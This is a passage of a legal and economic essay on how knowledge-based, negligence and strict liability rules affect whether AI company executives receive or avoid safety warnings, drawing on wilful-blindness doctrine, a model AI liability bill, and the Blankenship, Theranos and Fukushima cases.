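Assaf Hamdani's *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* (2007) makes the general version of this argument. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, so people who are genuinely ignorant can act without being punished. The law therefore gives them no incentive to find out more, and may discourage them from doing so.

Hamdani added that ignorance often harms people apart from any legal penalty, and if the harm is great enough, they will inform themselves whatever the law says. A shop assistant loses nothing by not knowing a customer's age, and may lose a sale by asking. The assistant has more reason to know whether the bottles contain wine, because customers would return them if they didn't. Hamdani predicted that strict liability, which also punishes the ignorant, would be most useful where people lose almost nothing by staying ignorant. He applied the idea to sales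 of alcohol to minors and to the criminal liability of corporate officers, among other examples.

Not knowing about a flaw hurts an AI executive more in some cases than in others. She needs to know if a model keeps crashing, because paying customers will leave. But if the model helps one user in ten million make a poison, the other users will never notice, and not knowing will do her almost no harm unless someone traces a death to the model.

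### Why the likely authors are at risk too

The simplest way for an executive to avoid written warnings is to tell staff not to write them, but this protects the executive poorly. An engineer who feels strongly enough can email a warning anyway, and a jury may then see both the email and the rule against it.

An executive who is liable for what she knew is safer if the people most likely to write a warning never learn of specific dangers. She can leave them off the launch team, restrict their access to test results or move them to research unrelated to products. They can still email her about the dangers of AI in general, but those emails are weak evidence that she knew of a specific one. These decisions are also easier to defend than a ban on memos, because companies also restrict test results to prevent leaks, and managers also leave people off teams for being slow or hard to work with.

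Suppose an executive is choosing between two equally skilled engineers to run safety tests. She expects the first to send her a well-founded memo about a 2% danger once a year, and the second to mention such dangers only to his manager. The first engineer costs her $150,000 a year more in expected liability, so she has a reason to choose the second even if she has nothing against dissent.

Being right does not help the first engineer, because executives have the strongest incentive to exclude the people whose warnings are most worth hearing. A vague memo from someone with a reputation for panicking might raise an executive's chance of liability from 5% to 8%, a small enough increase that she can ignore the memo. A careful memo with test results might raise it to 40%. If executives respond to this incentive, a company will have few warnings on file, and few people who might have written one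 will be at its launch meetings.

### Dividing what a company knows

A company can also divide its work so that nobody knows enough to write the memo. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis illustrates this in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) with an example about money. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to work out whether you have five dollars, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94.

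Most federal courts will convict a company of a crime that requires knowledge only if a single employee had all of that knowledge. Diamantis argued that this gives companies a strong incentive to leave information scattered among employees. He gave the example of a gas pipeline that explodes and kills several people. Office staff knew the safety standards and field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline, but nobody knew both, so nobody knew the company was breaking the standards. The company may therefore escape a charge of knowingly violating them. An AI company could be in the same position if its testers knew that a certain kind of prompt produced instructions for a poison, and only its product team knew that a new feature would let the public send such prompts.

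Information also gets divided among employees without anyone planning it. Senior executives usually know the least about day-to-day operations, and middle managers learn what their superiors would rather not hear. In the pipeline case, a technical fault might have cut the two groups off from each other, executives might have thought a link between them too expensive, or an executive might have cut the link to protect the company. Diamantis objected that the single-employee rule requires an acquittal in all three situations.

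The instruction in *Bank of New England*, which counted everything the employees knew as the bank's knowledge, was meant to deal with this problem, but Diamantis thought it went too far. In his adaptation of the case, two tellers each know about a different $5,500 withdrawal by the same customer, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions above $10,000. Nobody has added up the withdrawals, so even their combined knowledge does not include that the customer has passed the limit. He argued that the court treated the bank as knowing this too. If companies were liable for everything that could be inferred from what their employees knew, they would have to collect and process information far beyond the point where it was useful. Diamantis proposed that courts instead be more willing to treat information as a company's knowledge when it would have been easy to put together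 and when similar companies would have done so.

Neither rule applies to an executive on trial for her own crime, so scattered information protects her even in a court that would convict the company.

### The law's answer to deliberate ignorance

A prosecutor's best argument against an executive who arranged not to be told is wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents. It did not tell him that the fryer was a copy, and he found no problem. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find wilful blindness here. Under its test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The case was civil, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for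 Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

The philosopher and lawyer Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, described an executive whom the doctrine fits well. The chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the subject again, and not to discuss it with any engineers who might know. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, it would not help him to say that he had only suspected it.

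Courts usually justify treating willful ignorance as knowledge by saying that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as someone who knew. *The Point of Mens Rea* (Yaffe, 2018) defended this claim with a formal model in which a person who fails to inquire shows the same disregard for other people's interests as a person who knowingly commits the crime. Sarch accepted the claim only within limits and argued that courts need to restrict the doctrine so that they don't punish people more than they deserve.

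Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, thought that some wilfully ignorant defendants are less culpable than those who know and others are more culpable, and that courts were convicting people who did not meet the terms of the statute. In the leading case, *United States v. Jewell*, a man drove a car across the border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said a stranger had paid him $100 to drive it and that he hadn't known about the drugs. The court allowed the jury to convict him if his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

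That purpose can be hard to prove, because an executive can say she was busy. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on measuring corporate knowledge, proposes looking at how easily the company could have found out. If it could have confirmed a serious suspicion almost instantly and with almost no chance of error, its failure to do so looks deliberate. An executive who suspects a problem and won't open the test report has a weaker excuse than one who would have had to pay for six months of research.

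Prosecutors have not always used the doctrine of wilful blindness when they could. Sarch cites Judge Jed Rakoff's argument that they should have been less reluctant to prosecute the executives central to the 2008 financial crisis, who may not have asked about mortgage fraud because they did not want to know. To raise an ignorant executive's chance of liability from 5% to 20%, prosecutors and plaintiffs would have to prove wilful blindness in about one in six of the cases she would otherwise win.

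### Can the doctrine restore the incentive to ask?

In theory, such liability can reward executives for not being told. *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Giri Parameswaran, 2021, preliminary draft) models people deciding whether to do something that benefits society if the facts are good and harms it if they are bad. Each person has beliefs about how likely the facts are to be bad and about their own chance of being caught by a court. The law sets a penalty and a threshold, and people are guilty only if the facts were bad and they had thought the chance of this was at or above the threshold. A threshold of zero is strict liability, and a threshold close to 100% requires knowledge.

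Suppose a safe launch is worth $10 million to the public and a dangerous one costs it $90 million. The launch is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below S₀/(S₀ − S₁), where S₀ is the value of a safe launch and S₁ is the (negative) value of a dangerous one. Here that is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Parameswaran used this probability as the threshold for recklessness. He proved that it is the best threshold if people can't learn anything more and punishment neither helps nor harms society on net. People who ought to launch then face no penalty, so the law can use its heaviest penalty against those who ought not to. Under strict liability, a penalty that is right for people who think they have an even chance of being caught deters too strongly those who are sure they will be.

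A recklessness rule encourages safety testing among executives who are already worried and discourages it among those who are only slightly worried. For example, if a test is right 90% of the time and costs almost nothing, an executive who thinks the chance of danger is 5% should run it, because a bad result would raise her estimate to 32% and she should then cancel the launch. But she is already safe from prosecution at 5%, and a bad result would change that, so she doesn't run the test. An executive who starts at 15% does run it, because a good result would lower her estimate to about 2% and make her safe from prosecution.

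Parameswaran agreed with Hamdani that a mental-state requirement leads to too little inquiry of this kind. But he found that strict liability gives the right incentive to inquire only if everyone has the same belief about their chance of being caught. Otherwise, some people investigate when they shouldn't and others don't when they should. If courts ignore wilful blindness, the best threshold is between strict liability and recklessness. If tests are cheap, that threshold approaches strict liability as they become perfectly accurate.

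If courts do punish wilful blindness, the best rule has two thresholds. In the example, the threshold stays at 10% for executives who ran the test and falls to about 1.2% for those who did not. The executive at 5% must therefore run the test to protect herself. An executive at 1% can still skip it, and should, because launching would be worthwhile even after a bad result, which would raise her estimate only to about 8%. Parameswaran proved that under this rule, with large enough penalties, almost everyone makes the right decision about both the test and the launch.

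These results assume that the court can see exactly what the defendant believed, although Parameswaran found that a version of the recklessness threshold still holds when it can't. They also take each person's starting belief as given, but an executive can partly control hers by choosing who can talk to her. If her engineers think the chance of danger is 30% but she has kept their view from reaching her, so that her own estimate stays at 1%, that estimate is below even the lower threshold, and the court has no reason to blame her for skipping the test.

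In *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (2025), the economist Xiaoge Dong studied a game between a lawmaker, a principal and an agent in which it is possible to choose not to learn whether a task is illegal. If inquiry always gives the right answer, the lawmaker can set penalties that make everyone prefer the behaviour that is best for society. If inquiry is unreliable, there may be no penalty that produces an inquiry society needs, or none that stops a wasteful one. Dong found that penalties based on harm make useful inquiry harder to achieve, while penalties based on compliance make it easier but give the lawmaker less control. Combining the two can, within limits, recover the advantages of both.

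AI safety tests are unreliable because they can miss rare errors. A test of 200 drug orders, for example, can easily miss an error that occurs once in 10,000. If the law punishes only the harm, an executive who tested the product honestly and got a false all-clear still faces the penalty. A heavier penalty may therefore lead her to abandon a useful product without encouraging her to test it.

In Dong's model, incentives rather than good character keep people from knowingly committing the crime, and penalties instead affect whether they inquire. Similarly, in the $50 million example, at a 2% chance of harm, the executive never overrides a memo, because she either delays when she gets one or makes sure she doesn't get one. A shortage of trials over ignored memos would therefore not show whether the law was making executives careful or keeping them uninformed.

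### The executive who never suspected anything

Wilful blindness requires that the person suspected the risk. Sarch wrote that the criminal law treats someone who should have been aware of a risk, but wasn't, as at most negligent, even if an unconscious motive kept them from noticing it. An executive can therefore avoid the doctrine by stopping warnings from reaching them before any warning makes them suspicious.

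Suppose that in January she has the safety team report to the head of product, who will tell her only what he thinks she needs to know. In June the team finds that the model approves fatal doses, and he does not tell her. She knew in January that AI models sometimes fail, as everyone in her position does, but she did not suspect this model or this flaw. If she had made the same change in June, after hearing a rumour about the doses, she would look much more like the car executive.

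The legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, described wilful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive for not finding out. It can turn recklessness into the equivalent of knowledge, but it can't help a prosecutor who has failed to prove recklessness in the first place. Since most charges against an AI executive would be for recklessness, the doctrine may add little where the prosecutor most needs it. Simons also noted that courts have not applied it to results such as a death, only to facts such as whether a package contains drugs. (For deaths, the idea of extreme indifference to human life does some of the same work. He mentions an arsonist who turns off a video feed because she doesn't want to know whether anyone is in the house.)

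The requirement of a "high probability" creates a further difficulty, because an engineer may be worried about only a 2% chance of disaster. A prosecutor would have to define the hidden fact as something the executive might have thought very likely, such as a failed safety test. Sarch considered a suspicion of 30% or 40% enough for wilful ignorance, and thought the necessary level might depend on how much harm was at stake. A court that agreed with him could convict on a weaker suspicion if thousands of lives were in danger, but *Global-Tech* did not establish such a rule.

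An executive's reasons for closing the channel can also protect her. Simons discusses an example of Sarch's in which a drug manufacturer decides not to study a risk to a few patients, because the delay would keep the drug from many others who need it. Even if the decision is wrong, it is close enough to justified that the manufacturer is less culpable than one that knew of the harm. An AI executive could give a similar reason for moving quickly, and it might be true. Simons concludes that courts should narrow the doctrine sharply or, better, stop using it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly.

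The doctrine also does not cover an executive who keeps other people ignorant. Diamantis pointed out that if she stops the testers from talking to the product team, she has willed the team's ignorance, not her own. Sarch proposed that courts treat the company as having the missing knowledge in such cases, but that would not be enough to convict the executive. He also argued for treating some negligent people as reckless if they had a motive for not noticing a danger, which would narrow the gap if courts adopted it. For now the closest rule is probably Delaware's duty of oversight, but it is a civil rule, and the executive in the example could point out that she had set up a reporting system in January.

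### What a company loses by not knowing

Companies need information about risks to run their businesses, so they test their products even though avoiding liability alone would give them little reason to. Diamantis noted that audits make companies more efficient and help them prevent crimes by their employees. He cited an estimate that JPMorgan alone has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents. Banks are under unusual legal pressure to employ them, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies generally prefer not to know.

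An executive may also have a large personal stake in avoiding a disaster. Suppose she holds $1 billion of her company's stock and would lose $1 million from a delay. If a disaster would lower the share price by 10%, she would lose $100 million, so a 2% chance of disaster costs her $2 million on average. That is more than she would lose from the delay, so she would want to hear the warning even if no court could punish her. If she also faced a 5% chance of liability without hearing it, she would break even at a share price fall of a little under 5%.

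Hamdani's condition applies here too, and it depends on investors connecting the harm to the company. They probably would if a hospital's model poisoned twelve patients, but they might not if a model made it slightly easier to build a weapon and the attacker left no record of having used it. An executive's shares therefore give her a good reason to hear about dangers that would cause a public scandal, but much less reason to hear about those that nobody would trace to the company.

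The company can also use information that its chief executive doesn't have. Engineers fix most flaws without telling her, and a company can run a large testing programme while she sees only a line in a report saying that the tests are complete. Her ignorance becomes a serious problem for the company when a flaw can't be fixed before the launch date and only she can move the date.

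## The case for liability that does not depend on knowledge

If a court will punish an executive after a disaster whether or not anyone warned her, she gains nothing by keeping warnings from reaching her. Supporters of a third position therefore want the law to stop making liability depend on what she knew. Legislators could make liability strict, base it on negligence, or require her to look for dangers and punish her for not looking.

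The $50 million example shows how the choice affects both her and the engineer. Suppose again that he finds a 2% danger and that a delay costs her $200,000. The chances of liability below are invented, and each row assumes that only one rule applies.

| Rule | Her chance of liability after a disaster | Her cost if she never hears | Her cost if she gets the memo and delays | What the memo adds to her cost of releasing |
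|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 5% without a memo, 40% with one | $50,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Negligence | 30% without a memo, 50% with one | $300,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | 90% either way | $900,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |

Hearing the warning leaves the executive $150,000 worse off under knowledge-based liability. It saves her $100,000 under negligence and $700,000 under strict liability, because she can put off a launch that she would probably have had to pay for.

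The last column shows the evidence effect. Under strict liability, an engineer who can't persuade the executive gains no leverage by putting his warning in writing, but he also needs that leverage less. At a 90% chance of liability, she would delay the launch if she put the danger above about 0.4%. Under the knowledge-based rule, a memo changed her decision only if she put the danger between 1% and 8%. Strict liability would therefore already have stopped every launch that the memo could have stopped, provided the penalty was as large and she actually had to pay it.

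### The responsible corporate officer

American law already has such a rule for some crimes. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of an offence that she neither took part in nor knew about, if she had the authority to prevent it. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, though nobody had shown that he knew anything was wrong with them.

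The Court upheld the conviction because Congress had left the usual requirement of "awareness of some wrongdoing" out of the food and drug law. Customers had no way to protect themselves, so Congress had put the burden on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves". On that reasoning, an executive who arranges not to be told has no excuse, because she could have found out. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that courts should not impose it on someone without evil intent unless Congress has clearly told them to.

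John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and again the following March. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough, but executives with that authority have a duty to look for violations and to set up measures that prevent them.

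An executive can claim in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The defence would probably not help the chief executive who put her safety team under the head of product in January and so never heard about the fatal doses in June, because she could have changed the reporting line at any time. The prosecutor in Park's trial made a similar argument, telling the jury that Park had kept a system that had failed three times.

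One of those failures was at a Philadelphia warehouse, which the Food and Drug Administration had written to Park about in April 1970. Most of the people responsible for sanitation there were also responsible for Baltimore. Prosecutors did not need to prove that Park knew about the Baltimore rodents, but the Court let them use the letter to answer his claim that he had been right to trust his subordinates. An engineer's memo could be used in the same way against an executive who said she had left safety to the safety team. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented because he thought the jury's instructions were too vague, described the majority's standard as "the language of negligence". If he was right, the doctrine is less strict than it looks, and warnings matter more under it.

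The judge fined Park $50 on each of five counts. The maximum for a first offence was then a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, rising to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud. Courts have mostly accepted convictions without a guilty mind for regulatory offences with light penalties, but the penalties have become heavier. In *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (2019), the business ethicist John Hasnas cites two executives who each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine in the *DeCoster* case, and another who received three years and a $1.3 million fine for water pollution, although the pollution offence required negligence.

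Even these sentences might not make an executive want to hear a warning, because the doctrine adds to knowledge-based crimes rather than replacing them. If she reads a memo and launches anyway, prosecutors can still charge her with reckless homicide. Suppose the law adds to the original $50 million risk a strict offence with a 90% chance of conviction after a disaster. For hearing about a 2% danger to leave her no worse off than not hearing about it, the extra penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing about $8.3 million, and executives will differ on whether three months in prison is that bad.

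The doctrine also needs an underlying offence. The food and drug law covers medical devices, so it might apply to the hospital's drug-checking model if the Food and Drug Administration classified the model as a device. For most other AI products, legislators would have to create an offence first.

### A supplement maker's experience

Dietary supplement makers work under the same food and drug law. In *No one is personally accountable for AI*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) described running Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, for almost a decade. He wrote that his personal legal responsibility kept him awake at night, and that this was good. It made him worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist, and want problems to reach him early instead of being "smoothed over on the way up".

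Supporters of the third position would predict this, but it is one person's account of his own motives, in an article arguing for personal liability. Tsetis also invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He believes accountability would help such companies win the public's trust, as he says it did for his own company, so he may expect to profit from it.

Tsetis's proposal for AI is closer to the knowledge-based rule. He would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, or who ignore their safety teams' warnings. An executive could avoid liability on both grounds by making sure she heard no warnings. Tsetis would also punish leaders who underfund their safety teams, and ignorance would be a much weaker defense against that charge.

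### A strict liability bill for AI developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make developers pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". It covers general-purpose AI models from developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The deaths can come from one event or add up over twelve months. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

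*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives the institute's main reason: victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Internal warnings are the kind of evidence victims lack. Under the bill, victims could win compensation even if nobody at the company had written a warning, or if the company had discouraged staff from writing them.

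Warnings would still matter in several situations. If twelve patients died, the harm would fall below the bill's threshold and their families would have to rely on ordinary law. The bill also leaves negligence claims in place, so victims of a larger disaster could bring one alongside their strict liability claim. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, the bill makes the developer strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes over the next five years. A memo predicting that terrorists would use the weights to design a virus would be good evidence that the developer could have foreseen such an attack.

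The bill is aimed at companies, but its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over building or releasing models. A chief executive who runs launches herself might therefore be personally liable, which could encourage her to delegate them. The bill also does not stop the company from reimbursing her, because its ban on passing liability to others protects only people who are not frontier developers.

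### Evidence a company would still rather not have

Strict liability does not remove every reason to avoid written evidence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote that companies already have commercial reasons not to test dangerous products, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages testing further. Careful testing can help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk.

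Ramakrishnan thought that replacing negligence with strict liability would solve the problem only partly at most, because juries can still award punitive damages against a company that knew of the danger. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $100 million in compensation under strict liability, and a memo on file would raise the chance of a further $200 million in punitive damages from 5% to 40%. At a 2% chance of disaster, the company's expected liability is $2.2 million if it releases without having heard the warning, and $3.6 million if it releases after getting the memo. The company is therefore better off hearing the warning only if delaying the release would cost less than $2.2 million, and a delay could easily cost a large AI developer more than that. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thought this would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone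 can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more important, because causation is most of what the plaintiff has left to prove. Ramakrishnan gave the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show that an attacker used it, but if the weights are public, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Releasing the weights therefore gives the developer an advantage in court, even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will call the release careless.

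He also thought strict liability would give a company's lawyers and compliance staff less influence than negligence would. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the company's top lawyer can argue that better precautions might persuade a jury to excuse the company. An engineer who warns that one release is five times as dangerous as the other also has a better argument under negligence.

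### Negligence and the duty to look

Ramakrishnan preferred negligence for these reasons, and because it lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a product would earn its developer $10 million, bring the public another $100 million in benefits and cause $20 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would cancel it, even though the public would be far better off with it. Under negligence, a jury could find the release reasonable.

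A negligence case, unlike one about recklessness, is about what a reasonable company would have known and done. A memo shows that people in the company could foresee the harm, and often that they knew of a way to prevent it. It may be evidence of this even if the chief executive never read it. The company therefore gains less by keeping the memo from her, although it may still benefit if nobody writes one.

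Legislators could deal with that by making the company prove that it was careful. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime modelled on a British law about failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, so having no warnings on file would no longer protect it. A warning that staff had investigated and acted on would help the defence, which would give the company a reason to want some warnings in writing. But the proposal applies only to companies, so it would not worry an executive who cared more about her own liability than her employer's.

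Ramakrishnan suggested a rule that would hold executives liable even if they stayed ignorant of a risk. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that type of risk. An executive could protect herself only by hiring these outsiders, and it would be harder for her to move them off the launch team. He still doubted that changes to liability would be enough, and wanted regulators to make developers investigate risks before anyone was hurt.

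### Punishing people who were careful

The oldest objection to strict criminal liability, Murphy's, is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher and legal scholar Amy Sepinwall defended the responsible corporate officer doctrine against it. By Hasnas's account, she compared a company to a relay team, whose members all win medals if the team wins and all lose them if one runner took drugs. On this view, an executive who accepts credit for successes she had little to do with should accept blame on the same terms. This is a more convincing reason to take back a bonus than to send someone to prison, and Sepinwall herself recommended only mild penalties.

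Slabe made a related objection to strict criminal liability for AI companies. He argued that convicting a careful developer alongside a negligent one would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and would discourage useful work. He was more sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims.

Hasnas accepted for the sake of argument that executives could deserve blame without being at fault, but thought that punishing them in such cases would cause more crime. No executive can stop every employee from breaking the law. If executives face punishment however careful they are, he argued, they have no reason to take care and have a reason to hide violations from the authorities. Unscrupulous executives would then have an advantage over conscientious ones.

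The first part of this argument goes too far. Even if care can't protect an executive once a disaster has happened, it can make the disaster less likely, which is why she delays in the strict liability row of the table. His point about concealment is stronger, especially for warnings that staff write after the harm. Suppose an attacker poisons a city's water, and an engineer finds logs showing that the company's model helped the attacker plan it. Under strict liability, an email reporting this could decide the case, so the company would have a strong reason to keep anyone from looking at the logs.

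## Do written warnings prove knowledge to judges and juries?

Where liability does depend on knowledge, an engineer's leverage depends on how courts treat a warning that reached the executive. The $50 million example assumed that a memo raised the executive's chance of liability after a disaster from 5% to 40%. Trials can't provide better figures, but several executives have had to explain in court why they went ahead after a warning, and some of their explanations succeeded.

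### A coal executive's daily reports

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the mine. According to the Fourth Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Blankenship* (2017), federal inspectors had found 549 safety violations at the mine in 2009. Many involved poor ventilation or a build-up of combustible material, and both problems contributed to the explosion.

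Blankenship had been told about the mine's safety violations. He received daily reports showing its citations, and from the middle of 2009 a senior safety official at Massey warned him that the violations posed serious risks. The official told him that the attitude at many of the company's mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Other employees told him that understaffing was a key reason for the violations. Less than two months before the explosion, Massey cut the mine's staff, a decision Blankenship would have had to approve.

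Prosecutors could also show how Blankenship had responded. He had told supervisors to "run coal" and not to build overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. He had also told the mine's supervisor to reopen a section that had no legal return airway. Chris Blanchard, who was in charge of the mine, told a grand jury that Blankenship had said it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to comply.

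Blanchard was less helpful to prosecutors at the trial. Under nearly five days of cross-examination, he said he had not conspired with Blankenship, that many of the citations were not for serious violations, and that the government had threatened to prosecute him if he didn't testify to the grand jury. Blankenship's lawyers argued that he had wanted to reduce the hazards. The jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety laws, but acquitted him of the other charges, which included securities fraud and making false statements to regulators about Massey's safety compliance. The conviction was for a misdemeanour, while the other charges were felonies, as the Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017) points out. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors had not charged him with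 causing the miners' deaths.

The main dispute on appeal was over the word "wilfully". The trial judge had told jurors that it covered acting with "reckless disregard" for whether a violation would result, and the Fourth Circuit approved. It relied partly on an earlier case about a gun dealer who kept filling in forms incorrectly. A few mistakes might be inadvertent, but if they continue after repeated warnings, a court can infer that the dealer "simply does not care". The same reasoning applied to Blankenship because he had received so many warnings. A single memo from an engineer ten days before a launch is much weaker evidence for a prosecutor.

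Coal industry associations argued to the court that if reckless disregard was enough for a conviction, mine operators would be deterred from overseeing safety in detail. The judges replied that reckless disregard includes "the closing of the eyes" to a safety standard that the defendant should have known about, so an operator cannot avoid liability by failing to look. This is a good answer for mines, where Congress gave operators the primary responsibility for preventing unsafe conditions and inspectors enforce detailed standards. It would be a weaker answer for AI executives, who would have fewer such standards to ignore.

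Blankenship later learned that the government had withheld documents it should have given him, including records of interviews with seven Massey employees. In 2021 the appeals court let his conviction stand because it found no reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the result, according to the summary in Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

### The laboratory director's emails

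Theranos, a blood-testing company, told investors that its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Adam Rosendorff directed its laboratory when the company began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. In the days before the launch, he emailed the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, about problems with the tests. He testified that he also urged her in person to delay. Theranos launched on schedule, and over the following year he sent Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, more emails about unreliable results.

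The emails proved that Holmes had been warned, but she was on trial for fraud, so prosecutors had to show that she meant to deceive people. She testified that she had believed what her scientists told her about the technology. Her lawyers also used the warnings against Rosendorff. They argued that the accuracy of the results was his job, because federal law makes a laboratory's director responsible for the quality of its testing.

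In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It acquitted her on all four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three other counts. Rosendorff's warnings bore most directly on the patients, who were relying on the results he distrusted. On the investor counts, prosecutors had evidence of Holmes's knowledge that did not depend on what anyone had told her. For example, she admitted that she herself had put drug companies' logos on reports that went to investors.

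The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2025) affirmed the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. Holmes's objections included the trial judge's limits on her lawyers' questioning of Rosendorff and the admission of scientific opinions from Kingshuk Das, a later laboratory director. According to Law & Crime, the judges thought that any error in admitting those opinions was harmless, because misstatements about the device were "only one of numerous types of misrepresentations" that prosecutors had tried to prove. The court's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), issued that December, affirmed the convictions again.

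A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. Juries can differ for many reasons, but Balwani had overseen the laboratory day to day, so jurors may have found it easier to believe that he understood what the warnings meant for patients.

### A tsunami estimate that was nearly right

In 2008 a unit of Tokyo Electric Power estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the unit based its estimate on a long-term earthquake assessment the Japanese government published in 2002. The tsunami that struck the plant in March 2011 and led to three reactor meltdowns was about 15 metres high.

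The estimate also reached people who could act on it. Engineers presented it in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. In July he told them to have a society of civil engineers study the question before the company committed to any construction. The society had not finished when the tsunami came. In February 2009 the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting where a manager mentioned a possible tsunami of about 14 metres.

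Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them. Muto, Katsumata and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro, went on trial for professional negligence causing death, which should have been easier to prove than recklessness. The executives argued that the government's assessment was not reliable enough to act on without further study. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, reasoning that only shutting down the plant would have been certain to prevent the accident, and that the danger had not been foreseeable enough to require a shutdown.

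The acquittals of Muto and Takekuro survived two appeals. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* reports that Japan's Supreme Court upheld them in March 2025, after Katsumata had died.

Shareholders were more successful at first. In 2022, different judges at the same District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion, according to Fortune (2022)). The judges considered the government's assessment scientifically reliable and held that the executives had therefore been obliged to take precautions. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* notes that this ruling was at odds with the criminal verdict.

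In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the judges found the tsunami unforeseeable. They said the company should have respected the assessment, but they did not consider it "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

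Nobody seriously disputed that the warning had arrived. The courts disagreed about how much weight a reasonable executive should have given it. The warning's accuracy couldn't settle that question, because nobody could have known in 2008 that it was accurate. Muto's decision to ask for more study also helped his defense. An AI executive who receives an alarming test result could likewise commission a review and launch while she waits for it, though an American jury may not be as patient with her as the Japanese judges were with Muto.

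### What jurors saw in the Meta trials

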